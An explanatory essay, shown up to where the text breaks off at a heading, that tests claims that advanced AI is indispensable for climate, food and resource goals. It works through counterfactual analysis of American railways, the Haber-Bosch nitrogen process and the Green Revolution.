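# Is advanced AI indispensable for climate, food and resource goals?

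## What is claimed, and what "indispensable" would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) already contributes to work on climate, food and raw materials. Meteorologists use it to forecast the weather, engineers to run cooling plants and power grids, chemists to look for battery materials, and mining companies to choose where to drill. Some company leaders, investors and scholars claim that the world cannot stabilise its climate, feed everyone or secure its raw materials without AI more advanced than today's. If they are right, advanced AI has a strong claim on electricity, money and political patience, even from people who want to slow it down because they think it dangerous. If it merely helps, it has to compete with other uses of the same resources.

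### The claims and their contexts

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave the best-known version at an AI summit in Washington in October 2024. Asked whether the world could meet AI's growing demand for energy without missing its conservation targets, he replied, according to TechSpot, that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He thought better batteries and power lines would help, but that AI's needs would swamp the gains. He then made the remark that became famous, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". The word "problem" is ambiguous here. Schmidt had just been talking about the energy AI itself would use, but commentators mostly took him to mean climate change, and his comment about the climate goals gives that reading some support.

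Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made a similar claim to Ezra Klein of The New York Times in September 2026. *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Gordon, 2026), published in Jacobin, quotes him as certain that "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years' time. Huang added that the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy over the coming decade, and he advised anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI". He did not specify what AI would deliver, but said it could be solar, nuclear, fusion or hydropower. The remarks came near the end of an interview that dealt at length with the dangers of AI. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang also told Klein that laboratories unable to control their models should not release them, and that he called the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer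 of the field, irresponsible.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made a more sweeping claim two years earlier. In a September 2024 essay, he predicted "astounding triumphs" that included "fixing the climate" and establishing a space colony. A commentary in Project Syndicate quotes the passage as an example of Silicon Valley's optimism.

Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, and Rich Lesser, global chair of Boston Consulting Group, were more careful, writing in Fortune that AI "can be critical" to the climate effort. In their article, *AI could accelerate progress toward the world’s climate goals. Here’s how*, Brandt and Lesser (2023) wrote that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. They asked governments for data-sharing rules, research money and carbon-free electricity for computing. Academic economists have used strong language too, with a team led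 by Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics calling the use of AI "imperative".

### Three senses of need

People use the word "need" for claims of very different strength. A technology is *strictly necessary* for a goal if no route reaches the goal without it, as water is for surviving a month. It is *practically necessary* if other routes exist, but none that people are likely to take reaches the goal by its deadline without unbearable expense or hardship. A nurse who lives forty kilometres from her hospital, with no bus and a shift that starts at six, could cycle or move house, but in practice she needs a car. A technology is *helpful*, as a dishwasher is for cleaning plates, if it makes achieving the goal cheaper, faster or more likely, but the goal is still within reach without it.

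The claim that AI is strictly necessary for climate goals is hard to defend. Many of the technologies that net-zero emissions require already exist, as the Project Syndicate commentary points out, and nobody has shown that human researchers couldn't develop the rest without AI. The current dispute is over whether AI is practically necessary. Schmidt's remark is part of that dispute, because he doubted that societies would take other routes but did not deny that such routes exist.

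His argument has two steps, though, and the evidence for the first does not support the second. Even if governments will miss their climate goals because they are badly organised, it does not follow that AI would succeed where they fail. If governments are not building the power lines and wind farms they already know how to build, a better wind farm designed by AI would still depend on those governments to get built. The bet looks better if AI makes clean energy so cheap that poor organisation matters much less, but that claim about costs needs figures to support it.

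Altman's prediction that AI will fix the climate implies that AI is *sufficient*, not that it is necessary, since other means might also work. Huang's advice is worded as if AI were necessary (whoever wants the goal should take the means), but he named no alternatives and so didn't rule any out. Brandt and Lesser claimed only that AI would help. Even at the top of their range, other measures would have to deal with at least nine-tenths of emissions. Their figure also rests on applications already proven in 2023, so it is hardly evidence that the more powerful systems built since then, or still to come, are needed.

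### What a claim must name before anyone can test it

The claim "We need AI for the climate" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version would specify the kind of AI, the goal, the deadline, and what people would do without that AI.

The most important distinction, and the one speakers blur most often, is between narrow and advanced AI. A *narrow AI model* is a system trained for one task, such as forecasting rain or predicting whether a crystal is stable. *Advanced AI* means the most capable general-purpose models, which answer questions, write software and carry out research, together with the stronger ones that developers expect to follow. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) illustrates the narrow kind with a program that learns from past load data to cool data centres economically but could not put together a music playlist. It also classes large language models, the systems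 behind chatbots, as narrow, arguing that none of these systems thinks or understands. That grouping is too coarse for this question, because the money, the electricity and the safety worries centre on the general-purpose models, and a rain forecast that runs on modest equipment is not evidence that such models are needed.

Gary Marcus made this objection to Schmidt at the time, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. He argued that specialised systems might help with the climate, but they were not the ones drawing the huge investments or using all the power. He quoted the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich: "LLMs are not the AI we need to address climate change" (LLMs are large language models). Part of Marcus's case is now out of date. He relied on the failure of 2024 models at simple reasoning puzzles, and by 2026, as Gordon notes in Jacobin, AI was outperforming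 people on some of the hardest tests anyone had devised. The distinction between specialised systems and LLMs still holds, but it is harder to apply now that a general-purpose model can write the code for a specialised one. In such a case the question is whether people could have built the specialised model without that help, and how much later.

Goals vary just as widely. Gordon collects several from the industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered about a "perfect battery", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for carbon removal, clean energy technology and lab-grown meat. The investor Reid Hoffman mentions fusion power, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, has pointed to research on cooling the Earth with particles in the stratosphere. Each of these could succeed while the climate goal failed. For example, a perfect battery would not reduce methane from cattle, and cooling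 the planet with particles would not remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

Whether a claim is true can depend on its deadline. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so a cut in 2045 does not undo earlier emissions. Brandt and Lesser named 2030 as the deadline. Huang expected fossil fuel use to rise first and start falling some time in the following decade. That may be compatible with a mid-century target, but certainly not with a 2030 one.

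Speakers tend to mention the weakest alternatives to AI. Schmidt, for example, told his audience that "we're not going to get there through conservation". He may well be right that using less energy won't be enough, but that still leaves nuclear power, solar power, carbon taxes, electric heating and other options.

A testable version of the claim might be that, without general-purpose models more capable than those of 2026, no mix of policies and technologies that governments are likely to adopt will bring the world to net-zero emissions by 2050 at a cost their voters will accept. This is a far stronger claim than any for which Schmidt, Huang or Altman offered evidence.

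### Does the world lack knowledge, or action?

AI systems mainly produce information, such as forecasts, designs, candidate materials and plans. How much they can help with a goal therefore depends on whether a lack of information is holding it back. Economists and engineers call the factor that currently limits progress the *binding constraint*. Easing any other constraint changes little, just as extra fertiliser does little for a field that is short of water.

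Rehak argues that the world already knows enough to act on sustainability. He says people who expect AI to be the "game-changer" assume that the world fails to act because it lacks knowledge, which AI will supply. More data on deforestation, overfishing or rising carbon dioxide mostly show known problems in finer detail. He attributes the "action gap" to conflicts of power and interest that no computation can settle. He treats world hunger the same way. The options include cancelling debts, rewriting trade treaties, giving food away and sharing technology, and somebody has to pay for each of them. An AI system can work through scenarios, but people must first decide which options it may consider and what should count as a good result.

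He also warns that if AI cuts the cost of cooling a data centre, companies may find it profitable to build more data centres, and total electricity use can still go up. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. When efficiency makes something cheaper, people consume more of it, which cancels part or all of the saving.

Rehak's evidence for the action gap consists largely of scientists who have taken to protest because nobody acts on their findings, plus a remark in a satellite-imaging study that information is worthless unless it reaches the right people in time. These examples illustrate his view but don't measure the gap. The satellite remark even slightly weakens his case, because better forecasting and cheaper communication can help get information to the right people in time. His conclusion that a perfectly helpful AI system could only tell people what they already know is too strong,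 since farmers don't know when the rains will start and no chemist knows every compound that would make a good battery.

Knowledge and politics are also less separate than the dispute suggests, because new knowledge can lower the price of a clean technology, and a lower price can remove opposition that no argument would have changed. Gordon shares Rehak's view that politics is the main obstacle. He allows that AI might help bring about enormous breakthroughs well before mid-century, but doubts whether political relations would change fast enough to make use of them. The constraint therefore has to be identified for each task, rather than for "sustainability" as a whole, and it changes over time. Once a laboratory can predict thousands of new materials in a week, for example, the slow step may be making and testing them, and a better predictor then adds little.

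### Measuring what would have happened otherwise

Whether a technology is indispensable depends on a comparison with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the technology, once people had turned to the next best option. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. The next best option matters because almost any technology would look indispensable if it were removed and nothing else changed.

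Economic historians learned this from a long argument about American railways. Until about 1960, nearly all of them assumed that railways had been essential to US growth in the nineteenth century. Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) upset this belief, which Lance Davis calls the "Axiom of Indispensability" in a review essay on the book. Fogel, then at the start of his career, had expected to confirm the importance of the railways.

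He began with a point that applies to any popular technology. As Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains, the fact that everyone adopts an invention does not show that it is worth much. If railways had been a tiny fraction cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would have taken over all the traffic, and the country would have gained almost nothing. One has to know the difference in cost as well as the amount of use. Fogel therefore multiplied the two and called the product the *social saving*:

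social saving = (cost per unit by the next best means − actual cost per unit) × quantity carried

In an invented example, a farming district earns $100,000 a year and sends 1,000 tonnes of grain to the city by rail at $4 a tonne. A canal boat would cost $6 a tonne, including the cost of slower travel and of storage while the water is frozen. The railway's social saving is ($6 − $4) × 1,000, or $2,000, which is 2% of the district's income. Without the canal, the only alternative would be a wagon at $30 a tonne, and the same railway carrying the same grain would have a social saving of $26,000, or 26% of income.

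The second figure is also absurd if the grain sells for $20 a tonne, because no farmer would pay $30 to move it. The farmers would stop shipping, and the district would lose at most the $16 a tonne that the grain brings in after rail freight, or $16,000 in all. It would lose less if the land could grow something else. The formula tends to overstate the loss because it assumes that people go on doing exactly what they did before, whatever the cost.

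Fogel faced both difficulties in the real data. According to Leunig, the social saving for 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative to rail. But the United States also had rivers, lakes and canals. For trade in farm goods between regions, Fogel compared the cost of shipping wheat, corn, beef and pork by rail and by water on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. He raised the water rates to account for lost cargo, reloading, extra wagon trips, delay, winter ice and canal construction. Davis gives the result as 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), the country's total annual income.

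Trade within regions mattered more, because there the railway often replaced wagons. Fogel estimated the loss from not having railways in two ways. Adding up the extra transport costs gave 2.8% of GNP. Valuing the farmland that would have gone out of use because it was too far from water gave 2.1%. He then considered how Americans would have adapted. He studied the terrain as a canal engineer would and laid out 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that would have paid their way if nobody had built railways. With these canals and better roads, Davis reports, the two estimates fell to 1.2% and 1.0%.

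Fogel extended the method to all freight, but not to passengers, and put the total for 1890 at no more than 4.7% of GNP. Davis translates this finding into a three-month delay, meaning that without railways Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 on 31 March of that year.

### Why later estimates are so much larger

Critics objected from the start that railways do more than cut freight costs. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport lets other industries grow, and that many industries produce more cheaply when they are large. Leunig finds that David gives too few examples and adds one of his own. By 1897 the mail-order firm Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and canal boats could hardly have served such a business.

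Two more recent studies used far better data. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) calculated every county's "market access", roughly how cheaply it could trade with all the others, and used the link between access and farmland prices to estimate the effect of losing the railways. The working-paper version (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) reported that the value of farmland would have fallen by 64%, and that new canals would have made good only 13% of the loss and better country roads 20%. In the published study, the annual loss comes to 3.2% of GNP, close to Fogel's figures. Such a large fall in land value is consistent with a small annual loss because land value is a stock of wealth, and the yearly income from it was a modest part of national income.

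Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, then took up David's objection with newly digitised census records of manufacturing. They found that manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. In a perfectly efficient economy, the last dollar spent on inputs yields exactly a dollar of output. Here it yielded more, so factories were too small, perhaps because owners could not borrow or because firms with little competition kept prices high. Anything that led such factories to expand therefore benefited the country beyond the saving on freight.

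Suppose that at the canal price, farmers in the invented district would send 800 tonnes instead of 1,000. They lose $2 on each of those 800 tonnes, or $1,600. The other 200 tonnes were worth sending at $4 but not at $6, so giving them up costs about $1 a tonne on average, or $200. The total loss of $1,800 is a little below the social saving of $2,000, as Fogel would have expected. But suppose also that the farms are too small because farmers can't get enough credit, and that each extra tonne is worth $5 more to society than everything that goes into it. Then the 200 missing tonnes cost a further $1,000, which raises the loss to $2,800, well above what Fogel took to be an upper limit.

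Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, in the real economy of 1890, national productivity (the value of output less the cost of the inputs) would have been 5.5% lower without railways if the population had stayed the same. This loss is in addition to freight costs, for which they use Fogel's 2.7% (the sum of his 0.6% and 2.1% for farm goods), so their total is about three times his. If they instead let the population fall, because fewer immigrants would have come, the estimated productivity loss rises to 26.7%.

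| Estimate for 1890 | What replaces the railways | What stays fixed | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, simplest case | Wagons only | Goods shipped | Over a third of national income |
| Fogel, all freight | Waterways and wagons | Goods shipped | At most 4.7% of GNP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Waterways and wagons | Workers' welfare | 3.2% of GNP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Waterways and wagons | Population | 5.5%, plus freight costs |
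| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Waterways and wagons | Workers' welfare | 26.7%, plus freight costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The same, with Fogel's extra canals | Workers' welfare | 23.5%, plus freight costs |

The largest recent figure, 26.7%, reflects a much smaller country more than a poorer one, because the population is 66% smaller and the people who remain are assumed to be as well off as they were with railways. In the 5.5% case, everybody stays and crowds into the places with good water transport, and workers' welfare drops by about a third. The smaller productivity loss therefore goes with the worse outcome for the people living there. Hornbeck and Rotemberg expect the truth to lie between the two, and they get a loss of 14% with a population a third smaller. The results also depend on how inefficient the rest of the economy was. If only manufacturing had the gap between value and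 cost, the 26.7% becomes 16.5%, and with no gap anywhere this part of the loss disappears.

So the studies differ less in their facts about railways than in their assumptions about what Americans could have done without them, and in where in the economy they measure the losses. Whether railways were indispensable also depends on the goal. If the goal is an income per head like that of 1890, reached a few months or years late, Fogel's case that they were not indispensable still has force. If it is an economy as large as the United States actually had in 1890, with its millions of immigrants, it is reasonable to call railways a practical necessity. Hornbeck and Rotemberg conclude that the railways would not have been easy to replace.

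In their side calculations, Fogel's canals would have recovered only 12% of the loss, while railways that charged twice the price would have recovered 67%. If Americans had kept the network of 1880 and laid no more track, productivity in 1890 would have been just 2.6% lower. A worse or older version of a technology can therefore replace it far better than the technology it displaced. The same holds for AI. Claims about *advanced* AI depend on how much would be lost in a world that keeps the narrow models and general-purpose systems it already has but builds nothing stronger. A large loss in a world without any AI would be little evidence of a large loss in that one.

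Adding up direct savings understated the value of the railways, and it will understate the value of AI too if AI lets industries that are now too small expand. Those who argue for AI on this basis would still have to show which industries those are and what is holding them back.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions follow from the railway dispute, and they apply as well to fertiliser or a nuclear reactor as to an AI model.

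To assess a claim that AI is indispensable, a reader needs to know which technology, goal and deadline the speaker had in mind. The reader also needs to know whether the speaker meant that nothing else could work, that nothing else was likely to work, or only that the technology would help.

*What were the alternatives?* These include older methods, weaker versions of the same technology, policy changes, and whatever people would have invented or built if they had needed to, like Fogel's 5,000 miles of canal.

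The same percentage can come from a field trial, a price comparison, a model or an expert's guess, and these sources do not deserve equal trust. A measured gain in one step, such as a better forecast, does not by itself show that more food was produced or emissions fell.

When a technology achieved less than its supporters expected, the main limit was usually one they had overlooked: money, land, law, construction time or people's willingness to use it.

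## Nitrogen fertiliser and the wheat warning of 1898

Fogel looked back some seventy years to ask whether railways had been indispensable, whereas the chemist William Crookes argued in advance that a technology would be. In September 1898, as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, he told its meeting in Bristol that the wheat-eating nations would run short of bread in about thirty years unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from air. They did, and by the usual estimates nearly half of humanity now depends on that fertiliser, so few technologies have a better claim to be called indispensable.

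### Crookes's arithmetic

In *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes estimated that the world had 516.5 million "bread-eaters", up from 371 million in 1871, and that each needed 4.5 bushels of wheat a year, including seed (a bushel of wheat weighs about 27 kg). He put total demand at 2,324 million bushels. The last harvest had yielded 1,921 million, and stocks from earlier years had hidden the shortfall.

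He then reviewed the wheat-growing countries to see how much more land they could plant. He said the United States had no suitable prairie left to plough, the Siberian summer was too short, and frost, hail and locusts badly damaged crops in Argentina. He estimated that farmers could add at most 100 million acres to the 163 million already under wheat. At the world's average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the new land would feed the growing population until 1931.

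After that, only higher yields would help, and Crookes used results from Rothamsted, an English experimental farm, to estimate how much fertiliser they would require. A field there had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure. Over the next thirteen, with 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre each year, it averaged 36.4. Crookes calculated that each extra bushel took about 23 pounds of nitrate, crediting the nitrate with the whole gain although the field had received other minerals too. Raising the world's average to 20 bushels would therefore take 12 million tons of nitrate a year. The only large source was a strip of desert in northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. On a generous estimate, its deposits might last fifty years at a million tons a year, but no more than four at the rate needed to reach 20 bushels.

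Crookes proposed using electricity to make nitrate. A strong current makes the nitrogen and oxygen in air burn together, and the product can be turned into nitrate. Working from a laboratory experiment by Lord Rayleigh, he calculated that cheap hydropower from Niagara Falls could make nitrate for £5 a ton, against £7 10s for the Chilean kind. He also thought, wrongly, that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons. By his own figures, this would take about 19 gigawatts of continuous power, several times the capacity of all the hydroelectric stations there today.

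Crookes's goal was also narrower than feeding the world. He feared that "the great Caucasian race" would be squeezed "out of existence" by peoples who did not live on wheat. Because he thought maize, rice and millet were inferior foods, he gave little weight to the simplest alternative, that Europeans could eat something else. He acknowledged only at the end that the next generation might rely more on tropical crops.

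### From air to ammonia

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and no other element can replace it. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but its atoms are bound in pairs that plants cannot split. Chemists call nitrogen *fixed* when it is in a compound that plants can use, such as ammonia or nitrate. Bacteria on the roots of clover, peas and beans fix some nitrogen, and manure returns some to the soil. The geographer Vaclav Smil (1999) explains that the supply of fixed nitrogen almost always limits the yield in intensive farming, which makes it the binding constraint in the sense used earlier.

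The method that prevailed was different from the one Crookes had proposed. Fritz Haber, a professor in Karlsruhe, combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours the reaction. Heat speeds it up but also breaks the ammonia back down, and an iron catalyst lets the reaction run at a workable temperature. *From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient plasma-based NOX synthesis* (Rouwenhorst, Jardali and colleagues, 2021) describes a modern plant, which usually gets its hydrogen by reacting natural gas with steam. The plant compresses the mixture to between 100 and 300 times atmospheric pressure and passes it over the catalyst at 350 to 500 °C. Only 15 to 20% of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture until the ammonia condenses, removes it and recycles the remaining gas.

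Haber demonstrated the synthesis to chemists from the German company BASF on 2 July 1909. A bolt on the apparatus gave way, and Carl Bosch, who ran BASF's nitrogen research, had to leave before it was working. He still persuaded the company to take the risk, and he solved the engineering problems. BASF's factory at Oppau began commercial production on 9 September 1913.

### What happened by 1931

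Crookes's audience was sceptical from the start. His warning reminded The Spectator of the economist Jevons, who had predicted a coal famine in 1865. When the British Association returned to Bristol in 1930, opinion was still split. The newspaper report *Debt to Science* records that its new president, F. O. Bower, said scientists had saved the world from a wheat famine. In *Future Food Supply*, the chemist Henry Armstrong recalled a traveller who had also spoken at the 1898 meeting and whose stories nobody believed. Looking back, he thought Crookes "the greater romancer" of the two.

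The wheat market of the early 1930s supported Armstrong's view, as farmers faced a glut and ruinously low prices. Synthetic fertiliser can hardly have been the main cause, because most of the world's farmers were not yet using it. Smil (1999) reports in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* that fewer than half of American maize fields received any inorganic nitrogen even in 1950, and that in China it made up less than 2% of the nitrogen supplied to crops.

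Crookes probably underestimated how much more land could be farmed. By Smil's figures, the world's cropland grew from about 850 million hectares in 1900 to 1.5 billion by the end of the century. Those figures cover all crops and a much longer period than Crookes's forecast, but he had allowed for only 40 million more hectares of wheat.

In 1932 the Stanford economist Joseph S. Davis examined each element of Crookes's forecast to find out why it had been so wrong. His obituary, *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), gives his conclusion that politics and society, rather than nature, were the main obstacles to higher living standards. Davis could examine the forecast this way because Crookes had specified acres, bushels, tons of nitrate and a year. Crookes had also named a remedy, so anyone could tell whether chemists had found it. Fixed nitrogen also had few enough substitutes for a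 critic to examine each one.

Davis was right about 1931, but he was writing during a glut. The world's population grew from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 6 billion in 1999, and many of the extra people lived in countries with little spare land. The limit on land and nitrogen that Crookes described then began to matter far more than it had in his lifetime.

### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

Smil estimated that about 40% of the people alive in the late 1990s owed their lives to the Haber-Bosch process. He multiplied the share of nitrogen in harvested crops that came from synthetic fertiliser (44 to 51%) by the share of protein in human food that came from crops, whether eaten directly or fed to animals (about 85%).

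The share of the world's protein that depends on synthetic nitrogen can differ from the share of people who need it to survive because, as Smil points out, extra fertiliser in rich countries mostly added meat and dairy products to diets that already had enough protein. He therefore made a separate calculation for poor countries, where diets had little to spare, and found that at least 2.2 billion people there depended on synthetic nitrogen for survival. That was again close to 40% of the world's population at the time.

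He also made an estimate from the farming of 1900, which fed 1.6 billion people with almost no fertiliser. On the cropland of the 1990s, the same methods, together with grazing and fishing, would have fed about 3.2 billion people on the poor diets of 1900, or 53% of the population of the 1990s. On the diets of the 1990s, they would have fed only 2.4 billion. This method makes dependence on fertiliser look greater, but it assumes that without fertiliser farmers would have learned nothing else in a century. The simplest estimates for railways went wrong in the same way, by leaving out how people would have adapted.

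Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, allowed for some adaptation by assuming that, without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. On that assumption, synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of humanity in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that yields would have risen 20% without synthetic nitrogen. Erisman et al. estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Raising 1.9 by a fifth gives about 2.3, which leaves 47% of the 4.3 to be explained by nitrogen, close to their result. If better seeds, irrigation and machinery would have raised it by half instead, nitrogen's share falls to about a third. Nobody can measure the right figure, because the new crop varieties of the period needed fertiliser to give their high yields, which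 makes the two contributions hard to separate. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that published estimates cluster between 40 and 50%, but they share many of the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Other ways to get the nitrogen

All these estimates compare the present world with one that has no synthetic nitrogen. A world without Haber and Bosch would still have had some synthetic nitrogen, because two other industrial methods were in use before the Oppau factory opened.

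One was the electric arc that Crookes had recommended. Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde developed it in Norway from 1903, and by 1928 it was fixing 38,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. In the other, according to Hydro's *1900 On the brink of famine*, the German chemist Adolph Frank made the fertiliser calcium cyanamide from calcium carbide and nitrogen. BASF had worked on the arc before it took up Haber's idea.

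The arc process lost out mainly because it used too much energy. According to Rouwenhorst and colleagues, it consumed 2.4 to 3.1 megajoules per mole of nitrogen, against 0.5 to 0.6 for a Haber-Bosch plant today. At that rate, fixing the roughly 100 million tonnes that farmers now use each year would take 5,000 to 6,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than the United States generates. A world that relied on the arc would have had more expensive fertiliser, and so less of it and less meat, but it would not have gone back to the farming of 1900.

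Farmers could also have grown more legumes and saved more manure, and Crookes had considered both. He rejected clover because land that grows it too often becomes "clover sick", and he deplored the £16 million worth of nitrogen that British towns flushed into the sea every year. Our World in Data adds that legumes in western Europe then yielded less than half as much as cereals, and that manure only recycles nitrogen already on the farm. Much of the nitrogen in today's manure originally came from factory-made fertiliser.

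It would help more if everyone shared food equally and ate frugally. Smil calculated that the world could then manage with a harvest 10% smaller. At least a third of the nitrogen in its crops would still have to come from ammonia factories.

Two more recent papers model a world without synthetic nitrogen. Barbieri, Pellerin and colleagues (2021), in *Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability*, simulated the whole world farming organically and found that it would produce 36% less food. Organic farming also excludes synthetic pesticides, so nitrogen is not the only difference. But in an earlier conference paper, *Nitrogen availability is likely to challenge organic farming production*, Barbieri, Pellerin and colleagues (2020) attributed 77% of the fall in crop output to nitrogen shortage.

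Partial conversion looks more feasible. According to *Nitrogen* (2021), a summary from INRAE, the French institute where some of the team work, at least 60% of cropland could go organic if people kept fewer pigs and poultry, wasted half as much food and ate an average of 2,200 kilocalories a day instead of 2,890. The rest would still use synthetic fertiliser.

Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, give a much wider range, estimating that today's farmland could feed between 3 and 14 billion people without synthetic nitrogen, depending mostly on diet and how much nitrogen farmers waste. Only 44% of the nitrogen put on cropland now ends up in the crop. At that rate, the land could feed at most 7.4 billion people, fewer than are alive now, and only if people stopped feeding crops to animals. If that share rose to 70%, and farmers also recovered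 far more nitrogen from manure and waste and grew more legumes, the limit would be nearly 14 billion. The limit for a vegan world would be much lower, at 6.6 billion, because it would have no grazing animals to carry nitrogen from pasture to cropland in their manure. These are upper limits, since the model assumes that food always reaches the people who need it.

Fixed nitrogen is therefore strictly necessary for biological reasons. Synthetic nitrogen is not strictly necessary if the upper figures are right, but it is practically necessary for a population of 8 billion, because people are unlikely to make the changes in farming and diet that nearly everyone in the world would need to make to do without it. The case for the Haber-Bosch process is somewhat weaker, because another industrial method could have supplied part of the same nitrogen at a higher price. In 1931, neither synthetic nitrogen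 nor the Haber-Bosch process was yet necessary in this sense.

### Weapons, pollution and dependence

Crookes listed "even the extinction of gunpowder" among the disasters that a nitrogen shortage would bring. The Haber-Bosch process prevented this. When the Allies cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, its ammonia factories supplied the explosives instead, and Erisman et al. think this may have prevented a swift Allied victory. They also link Haber-Bosch nitrogen to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the twentieth century's wars. That figure counts people who died in wars fought with such explosives, but it doesn't measure how many would have lived without the process, since most armies could have bought nitrate from Chile or made it with the electric arc process.

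The pollution is easier to attribute. In 2005 farming used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, and people ate only 17 million tonnes in their food. Much of the rest escapes into air and water, feeding algal blooms, reducing the variety of wild plants and adding to greenhouse gases. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui find that losses from farming passed a proposed safe limit for the planet in the early 1960s, when the world had less than half its present population.

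Dependence also leaves farmers exposed when trade breaks down. In September 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz still closed, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) described a mixed picture for fertiliser prices and supplies. A month later, IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) reported that fertiliser had become more affordable, but warned that another crisis was inevitable and that investment now would determine whether it became a food crisis.

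## The Green Revolution and the famine it is said to have prevented

Nitrogen fertiliser was of limited use on traditional wheat varieties because it made them grow taller, and the stalks then collapsed in the rain or under the weight of the grain. Plant breeders solved this in the 1950s and 1960s by making the plants shorter, and harvests in much of Asia and Latin America rose steeply. People often say that the new crops prevented a famine, and that the American agronomist Norman Borlaug, who led the work on wheat, saved a billion lives. Economists have since estimated what the crops were worth, and historians have asked whether there would have been a famine without them.

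### Seeds, water and money

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid for Borlaug's wheat-breeding programme in Mexico. According to MIT Technology Review, he had made 20,000 unsuccessful crosses before he heard of a Japanese dwarf wheat that might make his plants sturdier. By 1964 he had the short varieties he wanted. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960. One of the first crosses its breeders made led to IR8, a short rice released in 1966.

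*Semi-dwarf* plants put more of their energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves, and their short, stiff straw holds up a heavy head, so farmers can fertilise them generously without losing the crop (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, *Two Blades of Grass*, 2021). Breeders call these plants, and the improved versions of other crops that followed, *high-yielding varieties*. The research centres gave them away, and farmers could save the seed and pass it on. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal and what is now Bangladesh were growing nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. By 1978 the area had doubled, to about two-thirds of all the wheat land in those countries.

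The seeds needed water and fertiliser, and farmers needed money to buy both. Punjab, where the new wheat did best in India, had a long head start. The colonial government had dug canals there, and in the 1950s and 1960s officials added rural credit and farm advice and merged scattered plots, according to *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, the former diplomat T.C.A. Raghavan's review in The Wire of Prakash Kumar's 2025 history. The historian Kapil Subramanian, whose 2015 study SciTechDaily mentions, stressed the power lines that ran irrigation pumps and the state's management of credit and grain markets. The Indian government also raised the price it paid for wheat.

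A commentary from the Institute of Development Studies argues that groundwater, farm chemicals and state purchasing mattered at least as much as the seeds. It may be impossible to rank these factors. Suppose tall and short wheat both yield one tonne per hectare on dry, unfertilised land, but with water and fertiliser the tall wheat yields 1.5 tonnes and the short wheat three. For a farmer growing tall wheat on dry land, switching to short wheat alone adds nothing, and adding only water and fertiliser gains half a tonne, but doing both gains two tonnes. Most of that gain comes from the combination, so there is no fair way to divide it between plant breeding and irrigation.

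### Where the billion came from

The figure of a billion lives goes back to *Forgotten Benefactor of Humanity*, a January 1997 article in The Atlantic Monthly. In it, the journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote that the form of agriculture Borlaug preached "may have prevented a billion deaths". He gave no calculation, hedged the claim with "may", and credited a way of farming rather than Borlaug himself.

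Later writers left out the hedge. The Mackinac Center, an American think tank, reported that the magazine had "estimated" that Borlaug and the people he trained and equipped saved a billion lives. It also gave the wrong year for the article. On the web page *American Hunger Heroes*, World Food Program USA repeats the title "The Man Who Saved A Billion Lives" and calls it "no exaggeration".

Econlib (2014) objects that India's whole population in 1971 was only 548 million. That counts against reading the billion as Indians saved around 1970, but Easterbrook was writing about several continents over three decades, in which far more than a billion people were born. His figure is possible, but no evidence supports it.

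When Norman Borlaug died in 2009, Nick Cullather, a historian of American aid to Asia, looked for the basis of the number of lives Borlaug is said to have saved. In *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy*, on History News Network, he concluded that all such figures rest on famine forecasts from the 1960s. The best known came from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs". The reasoning is that the new wheat must have prevented the mass deaths the forecasters expected, because they did not happen after it arrived.

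But Ehrlich had predicted famine even with an emergency effort to grow more food, and he was wrong. His forecast is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened without the new crops.

### The price of a ten-year delay

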